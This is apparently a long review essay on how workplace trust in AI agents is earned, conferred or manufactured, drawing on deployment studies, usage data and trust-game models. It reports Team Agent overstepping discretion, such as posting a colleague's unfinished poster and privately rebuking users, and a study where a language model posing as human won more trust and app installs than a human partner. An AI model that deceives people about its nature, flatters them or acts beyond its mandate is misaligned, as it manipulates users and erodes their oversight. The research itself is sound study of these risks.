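Relations between colleagues also depend on returning favours and treating others fairly. Yasseri, Cui and Mutzner (2026), in *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines*, review research on whether people extend these norms to AI. They write that people may expect an artificial partner to cooperate but feel less obliged to cooperate in return. Several studies have found a "machine penalty", in which people often cooperate less with a partner identified as artificial than with a human. People are also more willing to exploit machines and feel less guilty about it.

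In a 2019 experiment by Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues, participants played a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with a human or a bot and were told, truthfully or falsely, which it was. The bots were better than humans at getting people to cooperate, but this advantage disappeared when participants learned that they were playing a bot. Agents embedded in organizations usually face the same disadvantage, since their colleagues can see that they are agents.

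This evidence supports the sceptics' claim that agents take no part in the ordinary exchange of obligations. An engineer who gets a quick approval from a colleague owes him a favour that he may call in later. She may owe nothing to an agent that gives her the same help. People may also ask agents to do things they would hesitate to ask of a colleague. Yasseri and colleagues cite studies suggesting that delegating to a machine can make dishonesty easier, because the machine may carry out instructions that a human would refuse.

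People can depend on an agent and expect it to treat them fairly without feeling any duty to treat it fairly in return. In a 2024 study by McKee and colleagues, people preferred agents that seemed warm and competent, and the agents' measured performance did not fully explain this preference. Much of the research on cooperation with AI involves one person and one machine, so it may not predict how an established team would treat an agent over several months.

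In experiments by Makovi and colleagues (2025), rewards and punishments reduced people's bias against partners they assumed to be machines. People may therefore treat agents less fairly partly because doing so usually has no consequences for them.

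## The view that agents will earn trust as new employees do

Teams usually give new employees small, low-risk jobs first, see how they do, and then let them take on more with less checking. Some people expect agents to gain trust the same way. On this view, an agent's record of good work for the people who depend on it matters more than what it has to lose.

OpenAI (2026) stated this view clearly, though as a sales pitch, when it launched Frontier, a platform for building and managing agents at work. Its announcement describes how firms onboard new people, teach them how the business works, let them learn from feedback, and give them access within limits. "AI coworkers need the same things," OpenAI writes, and it expects agents that get them to become "dependable teammates".

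### Why small jobs come first

The view relies on learning, meaning trust based on past conduct. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) reports that people who see an AI system succeed think it more reliable, people who see it fail think it less so, and these beliefs affect whether they delegate to it. An engineer who asks an agent for possible causes of a bug is only consulting it, because she still decides what to do. She delegates if she lets its fix go live unchanged. An agent could therefore build a record as an adviser before anyone lets it act.

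The payoffs from the Trust Game help explain why people start with small jobs. Suppose a colleague gets 1 if he keeps a job away from the agent, 3 if the agent does it well and 0 if the agent botches it. Delegating is worthwhile if he thinks the chance of good work is above (1 − 0) / (3 − 0), or one-third. If a botched job would take down the payment service and give him −17, the threshold rises to (1 + 17) / (3 + 17), or 0.9. A colleague who thinks the agent has a 60% chance of doing either job well will therefore delegate the small one and keep the large one. Further successes may eventually raise his estimate above 0.9.

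He could also delegate the large job without thinking any better of the agent. If he can undo a bad change within minutes, the payoff from failure rises back towards 0 and the threshold falls. Wider autonomy therefore does not always indicate greater trust.

Some designers have turned earned autonomy into a formal process. *The Digital Apprentice* (2026) proposes an agent that at first only observes. Once a person lets it start work, it gains autonomy one skill at a time. Each promotion requires evidence of competence at that skill and a recorded human decision, while demotion is automatic when quality drops. *The Agentic Company OS* (2026) also attaches trust to individual skills rather than to the agent as a whole. At the lowest of its four levels the agent only drafts actions, and at the highest it acts freely and people audit the results later. A sales agent could assess potential customers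 freely but only draft contract terms. Some actions, such as legal commitments, stay restricted however well the agent has done elsewhere. The paper leaves open how results should move a skill between levels, which is the step where an agent would earn trust.

A more informal approach is for the agent to learn how much freedom each person wants it to have. Shukla (2026), in *Hedwig*, surveyed 21 software engineers and found that setting an agent's autonomy frustrated them and that their preferences changed over time. Hedwig is a coding agent that adjusts its own autonomy based on which commands a user approves or rejects and how the user corrects its plans. New employees learn what a particular manager wants to see in much the same way. Unlike the Digital Apprentice, which only a person can promote, Hedwig makes the adjustment itself.

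### An agent with a colleague's access

The best evidence on how this works in established teams comes from a study of Team Agent by Qadri and colleagues at Google Research and Google DeepMind. The five-month deployment produced over 41,000 turns of conversation, including more than 11,000 agent responses.

In each team, an administrator chose which folders, documents and bug lists Team Agent could open by default, and members could share other files with it. They could also withdraw its access, or tag any message or document to stop the agent from reading it. The agent was supposed to start private conversations only with people on an approved list. The developers kept what people told it privately out of its work in the group chat.

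Within these limits, the agent was free from the start to schedule meetings, create documents, comment on other people's work and join discussions unasked, all in the friendly manner its developers had given it. A new employee might have the same access on the first day, but would probably use it more cautiously.

In June and July 2026, the researchers interviewed 17 people from 11 of the teams, for about 45 minutes each. Eleven interviewees were software engineers, and the others were research scientists and program or product managers. The researchers chose some people with good opinions of the agent and some with bad ones, so the interviews show the range of reactions but not how common each one was.

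### Teams that treated it as a new hire

Some teams tried to let Team Agent earn their trust. One treated it as a new hire and gave it low-stakes tasks in the team's own chats, where members could correct its mistakes. A second team kept it in what a participant called a "walled garden". Another participant compared it to a junior employee, who gets easy tasks first and more power after doing them well. This participant thought an agent that started with difficult work and did it poorly would put people off.

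Another participant wanted an agent to prove itself on direct requests before it acted unasked. Team Agent had done the opposite: "It hasn't earned its space, it has asserted its space." The participant might have accepted more initiative from it as "earned agency".

The agent did some things that could have earned trust. When a technical lead asked it for a good design document, it found one that a colleague had posted a month earlier but that had been lost in the chat. The lead approved it. The agent also found a bug with an approach that one participant thought no human would have tried. In a channel of 1,500 people, it politely steered two users who were dominating the conversation into a side thread.

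Qadri and colleagues recommend that teams start with tight limits on what an agent does unasked and loosen them as it shows competence. The interviews are good evidence that people at work want this but weaker evidence that it works, because the teams that tried it often ran into problems that a new employee would not have caused.

### Obstacles to building a record

One problem was the agent's uneven skill. People usually generalize from what they see of a new colleague, so they expect someone who can track down a difficult bug to know which of two documents is out of date. This inference failed with Team Agent. One participant pointed out that an agent could be great at debugging and still get "all the social norms wrong", which is unusual in a person.

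Team Agent treated every file in a shared folder as equally current, so it quoted old notes as if they were settled policy. It mistook successive versions of a document for contradictions and left so many comments about them that several developers lost part of a morning. It turned casual brainstorming into documents that nobody opened. It also tagged a vice-president in 16 engineering bugs, apparently because of the person's seniority rather than any need for their involvement.

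Trusting an agent separately for each skill would help with some of this, but real tasks combine skills. Filing a bug requires both technical understanding and judgment about whom to notify. An agent given more responsibility because its bug reports are technically sound could still send one to a vice-president who should not have been bothered with it.

People also couldn't see what the agent had learned from them. One participant said that when they asked it to respond less, it answered "Sure", and they had no idea where, or whether, this had changed its memory. New employees may forget such requests too, but their colleagues have a lifetime's experience of how people take correction.

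Members of a channel can read and edit the notes Claude Tag keeps there, and Anthropic says administrators can view a log of everything it has done and who asked for it. Few employers have such a complete record of a person's work, so an agent could be easier to assess than a new employee in this respect.

Breaches of discretion may be harder to prevent. In one case, a participant had an unfinished poster in the team folder. When someone in the chat asked how it was going, the participant said it was looking good and that they couldn't wait to show everyone. Team Agent promptly posted the link. It had permission to open the file, but the permission didn't indicate that the poster wasn't ready to be seen. Most colleagues would have let the owner decide when to share it. Baier thought people count on this kind of judgement when they trust someone with something they care about.

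Other participants worried that the agent would repeat in a much larger group what it had learned in a small or private one. The developers strictly separated private conversations from group chats, which reduced that risk but made the agent less useful. One participant explained that a good program manager listens to what people say in private and acts on it in the group without repeating it. An agent that can't use private information in the group has no chance to show that it can keep a confidence there. Another participant admitted that even engineers sometimes couldn't tell what they should share widely.

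Early mistakes damaged trust. One participant soon learned "not to trust it" and began to ignore the agent, while another felt obliged to watch everything it did. People who ignore an agent stop collecting evidence about it, so they may not notice if it improves. This resembles the trigger strategy in the repeated Trust Game, in which one abuse ends trust for good. In the game, the prospect of losing trust gives the trustee a reason to behave well, whereas the agent may simply lose its chance to build a record.

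Colleagues were also less patient with the agent than with a new employee. One participant observed that people take time to explain things to a junior teammate but expect an agent to be useful from the start. This seriously weakens the comparison with new hires, who earn trust partly because other people teach them.

People's patience with the agent depended on how it was introduced. Those who felt they had chosen to experiment with it tended to forgive its failures, and one compared it to a puppy they didn't trust yet but found promising. A participant who felt that the agent had been "thrust upon us" resented almost everything it did unasked. Another did not remember anyone on the team agreeing to private messages from it, even though the system required an approved list. An agent's record may therefore matter less than whether people wanted it there.

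### Friendliness, feedback and private chats

Participants disagreed about the agent's friendly manner. One team gave it a name and female pronouns, and a member of that team trusted it more because it seemed to understand them as people. Another participant had never imagined that it would "try to be my friend", and a third objected to its emojis and attempts at humor. Some disliked its praise, which they attributed to language models' tendency to flatter users. A team can adjust an agent's persona, but that won't satisfy everyone if its members want different things.

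Feedback from the agent was just as divisive. When an engineering lead told it in a team channel to stop talking, it sent the lead a private message asking them to make such comments in private. The lead was impressed and showed the message to the group, and one participant concluded, "It has a feeling." In another team, the agent missed the sarcasm in a joke and privately objected to its tone, which left one participant "freaked" out. One manager saw value in an agent that would point out bad behaviour when nobody else dared to. Others thought only people should give feedback on someone's conduct or career.

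Several participants felt watched, and one compared the agent to "big brother". According to Qadri and colleagues, the agent collected and stored data the same way as the company's email and chat systems, but unlike them, it took part in conversations and commented on what people had written. One participant felt the need to always be positive in case the agent complained.

Some people moved to private chats without the agent, either to discuss sensitive subjects such as hiring or just to feel free of it. Another person suspected that their team was using its main chat less. If this happens, an agent may be included in the team's official channels but lose access to the conversations in which colleagues confide in one another. It could then build a good record on assigned work and still remain outside the informal network.

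The agent also got in the way of people helping each other. One participant described a "bystander effect" after posting a problem in a group thread. The agent would react and colleagues would assume that someone was dealing with the problem, but "really it's the agent and they're not helping me at all." The colleagues may not have noticed that the response came from the agent, so this doesn't show that they trusted it. Qadri and colleagues suggest marking an agent's actions more distinctly in chat, which might prevent some of these misunderstandings.

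### Limits of the workplace study

All of this happened in one technology company, whose staff are used to trying out new AI. People elsewhere might have less patience with an agent, or less ability to adapt it to their needs. Seventeen interviews are enough to identify problems but not to estimate how often they occur. The findings also rest on what participants said, so they can't confirm the suspicion that a team was chatting less.

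The study is weakest on whether trust grows over time, the question that matters most to the earned-trust view. The researchers interviewed each person only once, and eight of the 17 had used the agent for a month or less. The developers were also revising the agent during the deployment, so people who tried it in different months may have judged somewhat different versions.

Some of those developers co-wrote the paper. After the agent was already in use, the company brought in separate researchers, who alone chose the participants and analysed the interviews. The developers saw only the final findings and anonymized quotations, though they reviewed the finished paper and contributed to its technical description of the agent. Both groups worked for the same company, but many of the findings reflect badly on the product, which makes it less likely that the developers' interests shaped them.

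### How delegation grows with experience

Usage data from coding agents cover many more people and longer periods. But these agents mostly work for one user at a time, so the data show how much individuals delegate, not whether a team accepts an agent as a colleague.

People delegate more to agents as they gain experience with them. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed use of its coding agent, Claude Code, which at the time asked for approval before each action unless users changed the settings. People with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any approval in about 20% of sessions, a share that rose to over 40% by 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. Anthropic concludes that experienced users had switched from approving each step to watching for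 moments when they needed to step in.

The gradual increase may reflect trust building up with experience, but there are other possible explanations. Anthropic notes that some users may have been changing the settings to suit preferences they already had. People who reach 750 sessions also liked the agent enough to keep using it, and they may have been more willing to delegate from the beginning.

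Interviews provide more direct evidence of growing trust. Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its own engineers and researchers and interviewed 53 of them. Many described starting with simple tasks and moving on to harder ones. One compared this to using Google Maps, at first only for unfamiliar routes and eventually for the daily commute. Over six months, Claude Code went from typically taking about 10 actions before it needed human input to taking about 20. Yet more than half of those surveyed said they could "fully delegate" no more than 20% of their work. They tended to keep design decisions that required taste or knowledge of the organization, though they expected this to change as models improved.

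The agent was improving over the same period, so it is hard to tell how much of the change came from experience. Between August and December 2025, its success rate on the hardest tasks set by Anthropic staff doubled, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. Even a first-time user would have had reason to give the agent more freedom in December than in August.

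Delegation also depends on the user's skill. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examined about 400,000 sessions and rated how well each user seemed to understand the task on a five-point scale. The agent took about five actions per instruction for novices and 12 for experts. Much of that gap reflects differences in the work and in who was doing it, but after adjusting for these, each step up the scale was still associated with about 9% more actions, or roughly 40% more from the lowest rating to the highest. People may therefore hand over more as they get better at giving instructions, even if their opinion of the agent stays the same.

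Sometimes the maker widens an agent's autonomy for many users at once. In August 2026, Anthropic began starting new Claude Code sessions on several plans in a mode where an automated check replaces most requests for approval. Users who had already chosen a different default could keep it. For many of the others, the agent gained freedom it had not earned from them individually.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives a further reason not to treat every approval as a sign of trust. Users approved 97% of permission requests but rejected 39% of the agent's plans, which suggests that they read the plans but often approved requests without reading them. Users who turn off the requests may do so more because they are tired of them than because they are confident in the agent.

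Developers differ widely in how much autonomy they allow agents. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers and found that autonomy varied more from one developer to another than from one kind of work to another. An agent's good record would presumably persuade some developers much sooner than others. When asked what would make them grant more autonomy, developers wanted reliable agents, but more than half of their answers also called for firm limits on agents, ways to observe them, or ways to undo their actions. These features limit the harm a mistake can do, so they lower the threshold for delegating even if the agent is no more likely to do the job well.

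The organization matters too. Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026), in *The Shift to Agentic AI*, studied Codex, OpenAI's agent for coding and other office work. In the first half of 2026, the share of individual users who gave it at least one task that would take an experienced person more than eight hours grew nearly tenfold. The group of users changed over that period, so this growth does not measure how each person's trust developed. In a recent four-week period, fewer than 1% of active individual users had used Codex, compared with 17.3% of those on business accounts and almost all of OpenAI's own staff. Because all three groups could use similar models, Johnston and colleagues attribute such differences partly to the setting, including what managers expect and whether a firm has ways to review the work.

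People are less comfortable delegating when a mistake could embarrass someone. In *DoubleAgents*, Long, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked ten people to schedule a simulated seminar series over two days with an agent that wrote to the speakers. Participants could edit the agent's rules and email templates, and it paused to ask them about anything the rules didn't cover. Their comfort with letting it draft emails rose from about 5.7 to 6.8 on a seven-point scale, while their comfort with letting it send emails unreviewed rose from about 3 to only 4.3. One participant expected to intervene less once the agent had shown that it was "consistently able to do it correctly".

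People's comfort with letting the agent send emails unreviewed did not change significantly when the emails asked a speaker to clarify something. Such emails require the agent to notice what is unclear and judge how to ask, and a record of sending routine invitations is little evidence that it can. Two days may also have been too short for people to change their minds. Long and colleagues then tried the agent with two organizers of real academic events, in three deployments of four to 12 days. Both found it useful, but they kept the power to approve every action, so the trials did not test whether they would let it write to their colleagues unsupervised.

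## The view that colleagues and employers will confer trust on agents

Most people will first meet an agent when a colleague already uses it or a manager has just added it to the channel, and few will watch it for hundreds of sessions before deciding how far to trust it. Similarly, a new employee recommended by a respected colleague often gets the benefit of the doubt in the first week, before doing any work that others could judge. On this view, people trust newcomers mostly because of who vouches for them, so an agent's standing will depend more on its sponsors than on its nature.

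This partly answers the sceptics, because an engineer who recommends an agent risks her own standing, even if the agent has none to lose. But her colleagues may be trusting her rather than the agent. A colleague who approves the agent's changes because she vouched for it may have no opinion of the agent itself. *Same Team Label, Different Evidence* (2026), an audit of research on human–AI teams, warns that trust in an AI system cannot substitute for trust between teammates, trust in the mixed team, or trust in the organization using the system.

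### How third parties change trust between people

Other people's opinions matter most when quality is hard to judge. Burt (2000), in *The Network Structure of Social Capital*, cites Podolny's work on investors who cannot tell how good an investment is. These investors look at the investment bank's standing among other banks, so banks with higher standing can borrow more cheaply.

People may judge others by status even when they can see their results. McEvily and colleagues describe eToro, an online trading platform whose users can automatically copy one another's trades. Everyone's returns and risks are public, yet users rely more on status and visibility than on financial performance when choosing whom to copy. The platform also displays the most-copied traders prominently, so being copied can attract more copying. Similarly, a team with access to a full log of an agent's work might still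 judge the agent by who else uses it.

Third parties can also reduce trust. Burt and Knez (1995), in *Kinds of Third-Party Effects on Trust*, found that among senior managers, third parties raised trust within strong relations and lowered it within weak ones. They attribute this to gossip, which tends to confirm what the listener is already inclined to believe. Because disagreeing would be awkward, people will probably mention a colleague's successes to a manager who likes him and his failures to one who dislikes him. Both managers become more certain of their opinions without hearing the whole story.

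Burt's *Bandwidth and Echo* contrasts this "echo" with the "bandwidth" hypothesis, which holds that close networks improve the flow of information. The Trust Game models assume bandwidth, since everyone in them receives accurate news. If the echo hypothesis is more accurate, a close network can make people confident even when they are wrong. Burt reports that close networks are associated with distrust and character assassination as strongly as with trust.

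Shared contacts might sometimes soften distrust. Opper and Zou (2023) argue that a manager who has contacts in common with a difficult colleague is more likely to hear balancing views of that person. They expect this to help less when the manager belongs to a closed network, where people meet fewer perspectives.

If the pattern Burt and Knez found among people also holds for agents, it complicates the conferred-trust view. Almost everyone's relationship with a new agent is weak, so talk about the agent could easily lower trust in it. Two teams could also reach opposite opinions of equally good agents because one team was keen on AI from the start and the other was not.

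Recommending an agent also differs from introducing a person. If a colleague introduces the engineer to a friend, the engineer has a reason to behave well, because cheating the friend would embarrass the colleague. An agent may not care about embarrassing the person who recommended it, so a recommendation can only show how well the agent works.

### When a teammate vouches for an AI

Research on AI teammates supports the idea that colleagues influence how much people trust an AI. *You, Me, and the AI* (Erengin, Briker and de Jong, 2025) reports two studies. In an online experiment, people with work experience judged the trustworthiness of an AI without a body. The second was an observational study of how participants, who were given incentives, behaved towards an AI with a body. In both studies, a human teammate's trust in the AI strongly predicted the participant's own, but this link disappeared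 when participants considered the teammate less trustworthy.

In the observational study, the link between two teammates' opinions of the AI disappeared when one didn't trust the other. This suggests that people were responding to the teammate's judgement as well as to the AI. If they had agreed simply because they had seen the same AI do the same things, their opinions should have matched with or without that trust.

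For *Understanding the processes of trust and distrust contagion in Human–AI Teams*, Duan, Zhou and colleagues (2025) interviewed 36 people who had worked in three-member teams of humans and AI, where a teammate spread trust or distrust about an AI teammate. Opinions spread more readily when the person sharing them seemed trustworthy. An AI could also spread them, so an agent that colleagues already trust might help a new one gain acceptance. Interviews can show how people understood these influences, but people may not notice everything that sways them.

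The effect of friendship is less clear. In a simulated threat-detection task with 64 participants, pairs of friends and pairs of strangers worked with two drones over 15 sessions. They rated the drones they had dealt with themselves and those they knew only indirectly. Friends trusted each other much more than strangers did, but trust in the drones spread about equally in both kinds of pair. This need not contradict Erengin and colleagues, since a stranger who has given no cause for doubt may be persuasive enough even though a teammate who seems untrustworthy is not.

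Distrust of AI agents may spread more easily than trust. It did so both within and between teams in a laboratory experiment by Duan and colleagues, in which 40 participants worked in pairs of linked teams on simulated reconnaissance flights. Each team had two people and an AI. Within a team, opinions developed through direct dealings with the AI, while between teams people were more susceptible to distrust that reached them by word of mouth. They also favoured their own team when deciding whose opinion to trust. The experiment had only about ten pairs of teams, so the size of these effects is uncertain.

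An agent might therefore need several recommendations to join a new team but lose its place after a single complaint, even one from people who have never worked with that team's copy of it.

### Imitation, sponsorship and job titles

People can question someone who personally endorses an agent, but they can also imitate a team that uses one without asking what the team thinks of it. The experiment by Barrera and Buskens suggests that this habit is hard to break. Its 188 investors copied what others sent to the same recipient even when they could see how much that recipient had sent back. The amounts sent back to others had little separate effect on their decisions. They responded only to the other investor's latest move, not to earlier ones.

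The investors hardly copied people who were dealing with a different recipient. But a billing team could copy the fraud team's decision about an agent without realizing that its own agent is a different one, because the two may share a name and a model but have separate notes and permissions.

Managers can sponsor an agent by choosing it, paying for it and encouraging people to use it. Evidence from ordinary chatbots suggests that this affects behaviour more than outside experts' opinions do. For *The Adoption of ChatGPT* (2024), Humlum and Vestergaard surveyed 100,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations and told some of them how much time experts thought ChatGPT could save them. These workers came to expect larger savings, but a follow-up survey found that they were no more likely to start using it, according to Chicago Booth. Humlum and Vestergaard later found that take-up of chatbots was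 83% among workers whose employers encouraged it, compared with 47% among those whose employers did not.

Employers that encourage AI use often provide other help too, so it is hard to say how much their endorsement contributes by itself. *From Exposure to Adoption* (2026), a paper on European workplaces, cites evidence that better-managed organizations have more workers using AI, partly because they provide access to tools, training and formal endorsement. Workers can use many chatbots without their employer's help, but an embedded agent usually needs an administrator to give it an account and access. Sponsorship may therefore matter more for agents than for chatbots.

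However, people may use an agent without trusting it. Someone whose manager expects her to use one may still check every line it writes. People were less patient with Team Agent when they felt it had been forced on them, so Qadri and colleagues recommend that each team consent to an agent before it arrives. One participant's team had long experimented with AI to improve its report writing and saw Team Agent as part of that effort.

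A formal title is weaker still as evidence of quality. It describes what an agent is supposed to do and perhaps who is responsible for it, but an administrator can assign one before the agent has done any work. Team Agent's developers presented it as a teammate, but some participants gave it a lower rank, such as "talkative intern" or "failing apprentice". Another compared it to an intern with nine people telling it what to do. Some disliked taking direction from it, while others wanted it to challenge them. A title can establish who may give the agent orders without persuading anyone to take its advice. Wiles and colleagues ran an experiment on a separate question, whether a place on the organization chart changes how carefully people check an agent's work.

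### How one recommendation can spread to three teams

These ways of conferring trust can combine to give an agent a strong reputation from very little evidence. Suppose Nadia, a respected engineer on the payments team, assigns an agent 20 small bug fixes. She reads each one and finds no mistakes. She tells Omar, who leads the billing team, that the agent is good at small fixes as long as someone reads them. Omar trusts her and adds the agent to billing's code repository.

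The fraud team notices that billing uses the agent and starts using it too. Nobody on the fraud team has spoken to Nadia or heard her condition about reading the fixes. They ask the agent to change the rules that block suspicious payments, a task it never did for her. The manager of the mobile team then sees that three teams have adopted the agent, takes this as a good sign, and makes it the official reviewer of the mobile team's code.

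| Team | Reason for adopting the agent | Jobs checked beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Payments | Nadia's trial | 20 |
| Billing | Nadia's recommendation | 0 |
| Fraud | Billing uses it | 0 |
| Mobile | Three other teams use it | 0 |

A new employee who hears that four teams use the agent might assume all four have judged it. Suppose she starts out thinking the agent is equally likely to be reliable or unreliable. She also believes a careful tester would recommend a reliable agent 80% of the time and an unreliable one 20% of the time. A recommendation is then four times as likely if the agent is reliable, so one recommendation raises her estimate that it is reliable from 50% to 80%. Four independent recommendations would each multiply the odds by four, bringing them to 256 to 1, or more than 99%.

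But only Nadia tested the agent. If the other teams would have followed her whether or not the agent was reliable, their decisions add no evidence. In that case, the new employee has counted Nadia's opinion four times, and the estimate should stay at 80%.

Even Nadia's evidence is limited. An agent that botches one job in ten still has about a 12% chance of completing 20 in a row without a mistake. A 90% success rate would only just justify giving it the risky job in the earlier example, where a failure would take down the payment service. Her trial also provides little evidence about how well the agent would handle fraud rules or code review.

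Her warning to read the fixes disappeared after one retelling. In an article that draws on Plotkin's work on gossip and reputation, the John Templeton Foundation notes that long chains of gossip can add noise, and asks whether a mistaken consensus can become entrenched. People may be especially likely to leave out the conditions attached to a recommendation, because "it's good" is easier to repeat than an account of what the agent did and who checked it.

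The three teams could still gather the missing evidence by reading the agent's early work as carefully as Nadia did. If its reputation persuades them that they don't need to, they could use it for months without learning much. More teams would be using the agent, but the number of checked jobs would still be 20. This could happen even if everyone acted in good faith, though someone who wanted to plant an untrustworthy agent could also exploit it.

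If the mobile team then had a bad week with the agent, the news might spread faster than Nadia's praise had. All four teams might drop the agent because of a fault in one team's settings, perhaps on as little evidence as they had for adopting it.

### When borrowed trust is well founded

Defenders of conferred trust can reply that people would get little done if they had to test everything themselves. If Nadia had checked 500 of the agent's changes over six months, including plenty of billing work, Omar would learn more from her than from his own one-week trial, so he would be sensible to trust the agent on her word.

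This is a good reply when the endorser has seen how the agent's work turned out, rather than merely used the agent a lot. Someone who has approved 500 changes without reading them has little idea how many were wrong. The endorser's experience must also be with similar work, because agents' skills are uneven, and with an agent set up much like the one the listener will use.

The endorser also has to be candid. Nadia might hesitate to report later failures because she vouched for the agent, and a manager who paid for it might have an even stronger reason to stay quiet. *Reputation on the Line* (2025), a study of trust in high-risk work, notes that researchers know very little about what motivates third parties to share information. The risk of losing colleagues' respect over a careless recommendation gives an endorser a reason to be careful beforehand, but it can also make it harder to admit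 a mistake afterwards.

Additional endorsements add evidence only to the extent that they rest on separate experience. If billing and fraud had each checked 20 jobs of their own before speaking to Nadia, their agreement would be evidence, though their tests might all miss the same type of error. An employer could record who tested the agent, on what work and with which version, so that a team considering it could tell whether three teams had each tested it or one had tested it and the other two had copied that team's decision.

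Such a record might persuade people less than a friend's word would. The Danish workers who received expert assessments changed their expectations but not their behaviour, while participants in Erengin and colleagues' studies followed teammates they trusted. But a trustworthy teammate may have seen little of the agent's work, so Omar should ask Nadia what tasks she gave it and how she checked the results.

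## The view that trust in agents can be manufactured

Nadia's recommendation spread further than her evidence justified, but everyone who acted on it meant well. Some people argue that an agent, or whoever controls it, can also deliberately produce the signs that colleagues take as evidence of trustworthiness, such as patience, warmth and a good memory for personal details. The confidence tricksters Granovetter describes did this by faking friendship. Agents could do it with less effort and with many more people at once.

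Trustees benefit from being trusted whether they plan to honour that trust or abuse it. In the Trust Game, the engineer gets 3 if she honours her colleague's trust, 5 if she abuses it, and 1 if he declines to trust her. Beckert (2005), in *Trust and the Performative Construction of Markets*, argues from similar payoffs that researchers have concentrated on the trustor's decision and neglected what trustees do beforehand to look trustworthy. Honest and dishonest sellers both want customers to believe them, so both will try to look honest.

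### What makes a sign of trustworthiness informative

People cannot observe honesty or goodwill directly, so they infer them from signs such as how someone dresses and speaks. They then have to decide whether to trust those signs. In a 2001 essay, Michael Bacharach and Diego Gambetta call this the "secondary problem of trust" (Cook, *Trust in Society*, 2001).

The solution draws on signalling theory, which the economist Michael Spence developed in the 1970s. An employer can't see how good an applicant is, but a diploma is informative only if good workers can get one more easily than bad workers can. Beckert quotes an equivalent condition for trust: a sign is safe from imitation only if trustworthy people can display it and opportunists cannot.

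The price need not differ between the two, as long as the sign costs an impostor more than the trust is worth. Przepiorka and Diekmann (2013), in *Temporal Embeddedness and Signals of Trustworthiness*, model trustees who all pay the same price, c, but differ in how long they expect the relationship to last. It ends as soon as the trustor refuses or the trustee cheats. An impostor who plans to cheat at once gains T − P from being trusted. An honest trustee who expects another round with probability w gains R / (1 − w) − P. The sign separates them if

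R / (1 − w) − P > c > T − P

With the engineer's payoffs and w at 0.9, being trusted is worth 29 points to an honest trustee and 4 to an impostor. A sign that reduces the trustee's payoff by 10 points is therefore worth displaying only for the honest one. If it reduces the payoff by only 1 point, both will display it, and the trustor can't tell them apart.

Experiments give the theory partial support. Przepiorka and Diekmann describe a 2007 study by Bolle and Kaehler in which trustees could first give the trustor a gift that only honest trustees could afford, and participants behaved roughly as predicted. Przepiorka and Diekmann's own experiments in Britain, Russia and Switzerland confirmed most of their hypotheses, but giving trustees a way to signal did not raise trust overall and sometimes lowered it. The researchers think this happened because many trustees who would have profited from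 cheating were honest anyway.

Beckert doubts that people can read signs as well as the theory requires. New signs keep appearing, and trustees learn which ones work. A dishonest trustee may be able to spend more on looking honest than an honest one can. For example, a company that spent less on making an agent reliable could use the savings to make it likeable.

### Signs that cost an agent almost nothing

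An engineer who spends an hour explaining a system to a confused colleague gives up an hour of her own work. Remembering his daughter's exam takes attention, and answering his question at ten at night takes up part of her evening. People seldom go to this trouble for a colleague they neither care about nor expect to need, which is why McAllister treated help beyond the job as evidence of concern.

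An agent can explain the same point ten times without neglecting anything else. It can look up the daughter's exam in its notes and reply at any hour. The computing costs a little money, but about the same amount whether or not the agent is reliable and the people behind it are honest. In the formula, c falls to almost zero, far below the 4 points an impostor could gain.

The odds calculation used for Nadia's recommendation can also be applied to such gestures. If a caring newcomer is four times as likely as an indifferent one to remember the exam, three independent gestures of this kind should raise the colleague's estimate that the newcomer cares from 50% to more than 98%. But an agent that stores everything would remember the exam whether or not it cared, so his estimate should stay at 50%. If he judges the agent as he would a person, he will become almost certain that it cares, even though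 its gestures are no evidence of that.

An agent's patience is still useful to the person dealing with it, even though it is not evidence of goodwill. Other signs can still be evidence of trustworthiness. Przepiorka and Diekmann give the example of a used-car dealer who can't afford to offer a three-year guarantee because he knows the cars are bad. Similarly, a promise to pay for an agent's mistakes would cost the maker of an unreliable agent more than the maker of a reliable one, so customers could learn something about the agent's reliability from the promise that they can't learn from its manners.

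### A week of messages from a disguised model

The most direct evidence that a language model can win trust with such signs comes from research on fraud. In romance-baiting scams, criminals befriend people online for weeks or months and then steer them towards fake investments. Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2026), in *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, tested whether a model could do the befriending. They told volunteers the study was about how people form relationships online, and asked them to text two partners every day for a week. One partner was a person with six hours of training, and the other was a language model told to pass as human. Both offered friendly emotional support, and on the last day both asked the participant to install a harmless app.

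The 22 people who finished the week trusted the model more than the human partner (p = 0.007). The difference was clearest for emotional trust and felt connection, and weaker for reliability, where chance could more easily explain it (p = 0.076). In McAllister's terms, the model mainly earned more affect-based trust. One participant called it "a very good listener". When asked to install an app, 46% of people did so for the model and 18% for the human partner.

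Those percentages amount to about ten people against four. Ten more had enrolled but dropped out, mostly for lack of time or interest. The two partners also recommended different apps, so some participants may have preferred a productivity app to a puzzle. The human partners were university staff who did this as part of their jobs, and experienced scammers might have done better. Gressel and colleagues conclude cautiously that language models "may match humans" at building emotional trust, which the evidence supports better than a claim that the models are superior.

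The result also depended on participants not knowing that one partner was a machine. Some had moments of doubt, in one case because the partner's answers were so "nice and caring", but nearly all of them decided they were talking to a person. When the researchers revealed the deception, 20 of the 22 correctly picked out the machine. Gressel and colleagues attribute this to hindsight, but the clues may also have been visible all week, when participants had no reason to act on them. Embedded agents are usually labeled as AI, and this experiment can't show how much of the trust would have remained if the machine had been labeled too.

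The participants had no shared work to judge their partners by and no mutual acquaintances to ask, whereas colleagues usually have both. The findings therefore apply most directly to people who can judge a partner only by its manner, such as someone in the first week with a new agent.

Attentive conversation still cost money. Gressel and colleagues also interviewed 145 people from inside scam operations, many of them trafficking victims. All 34 interviewed from late 2024 onwards mentioned using ChatGPT in their daily work, for tasks such as translating and polishing messages. But insiders said that forced labour cost less than having models run the conversations, which the researchers expect to change as prices fall.

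### Hidden teammates and flattery

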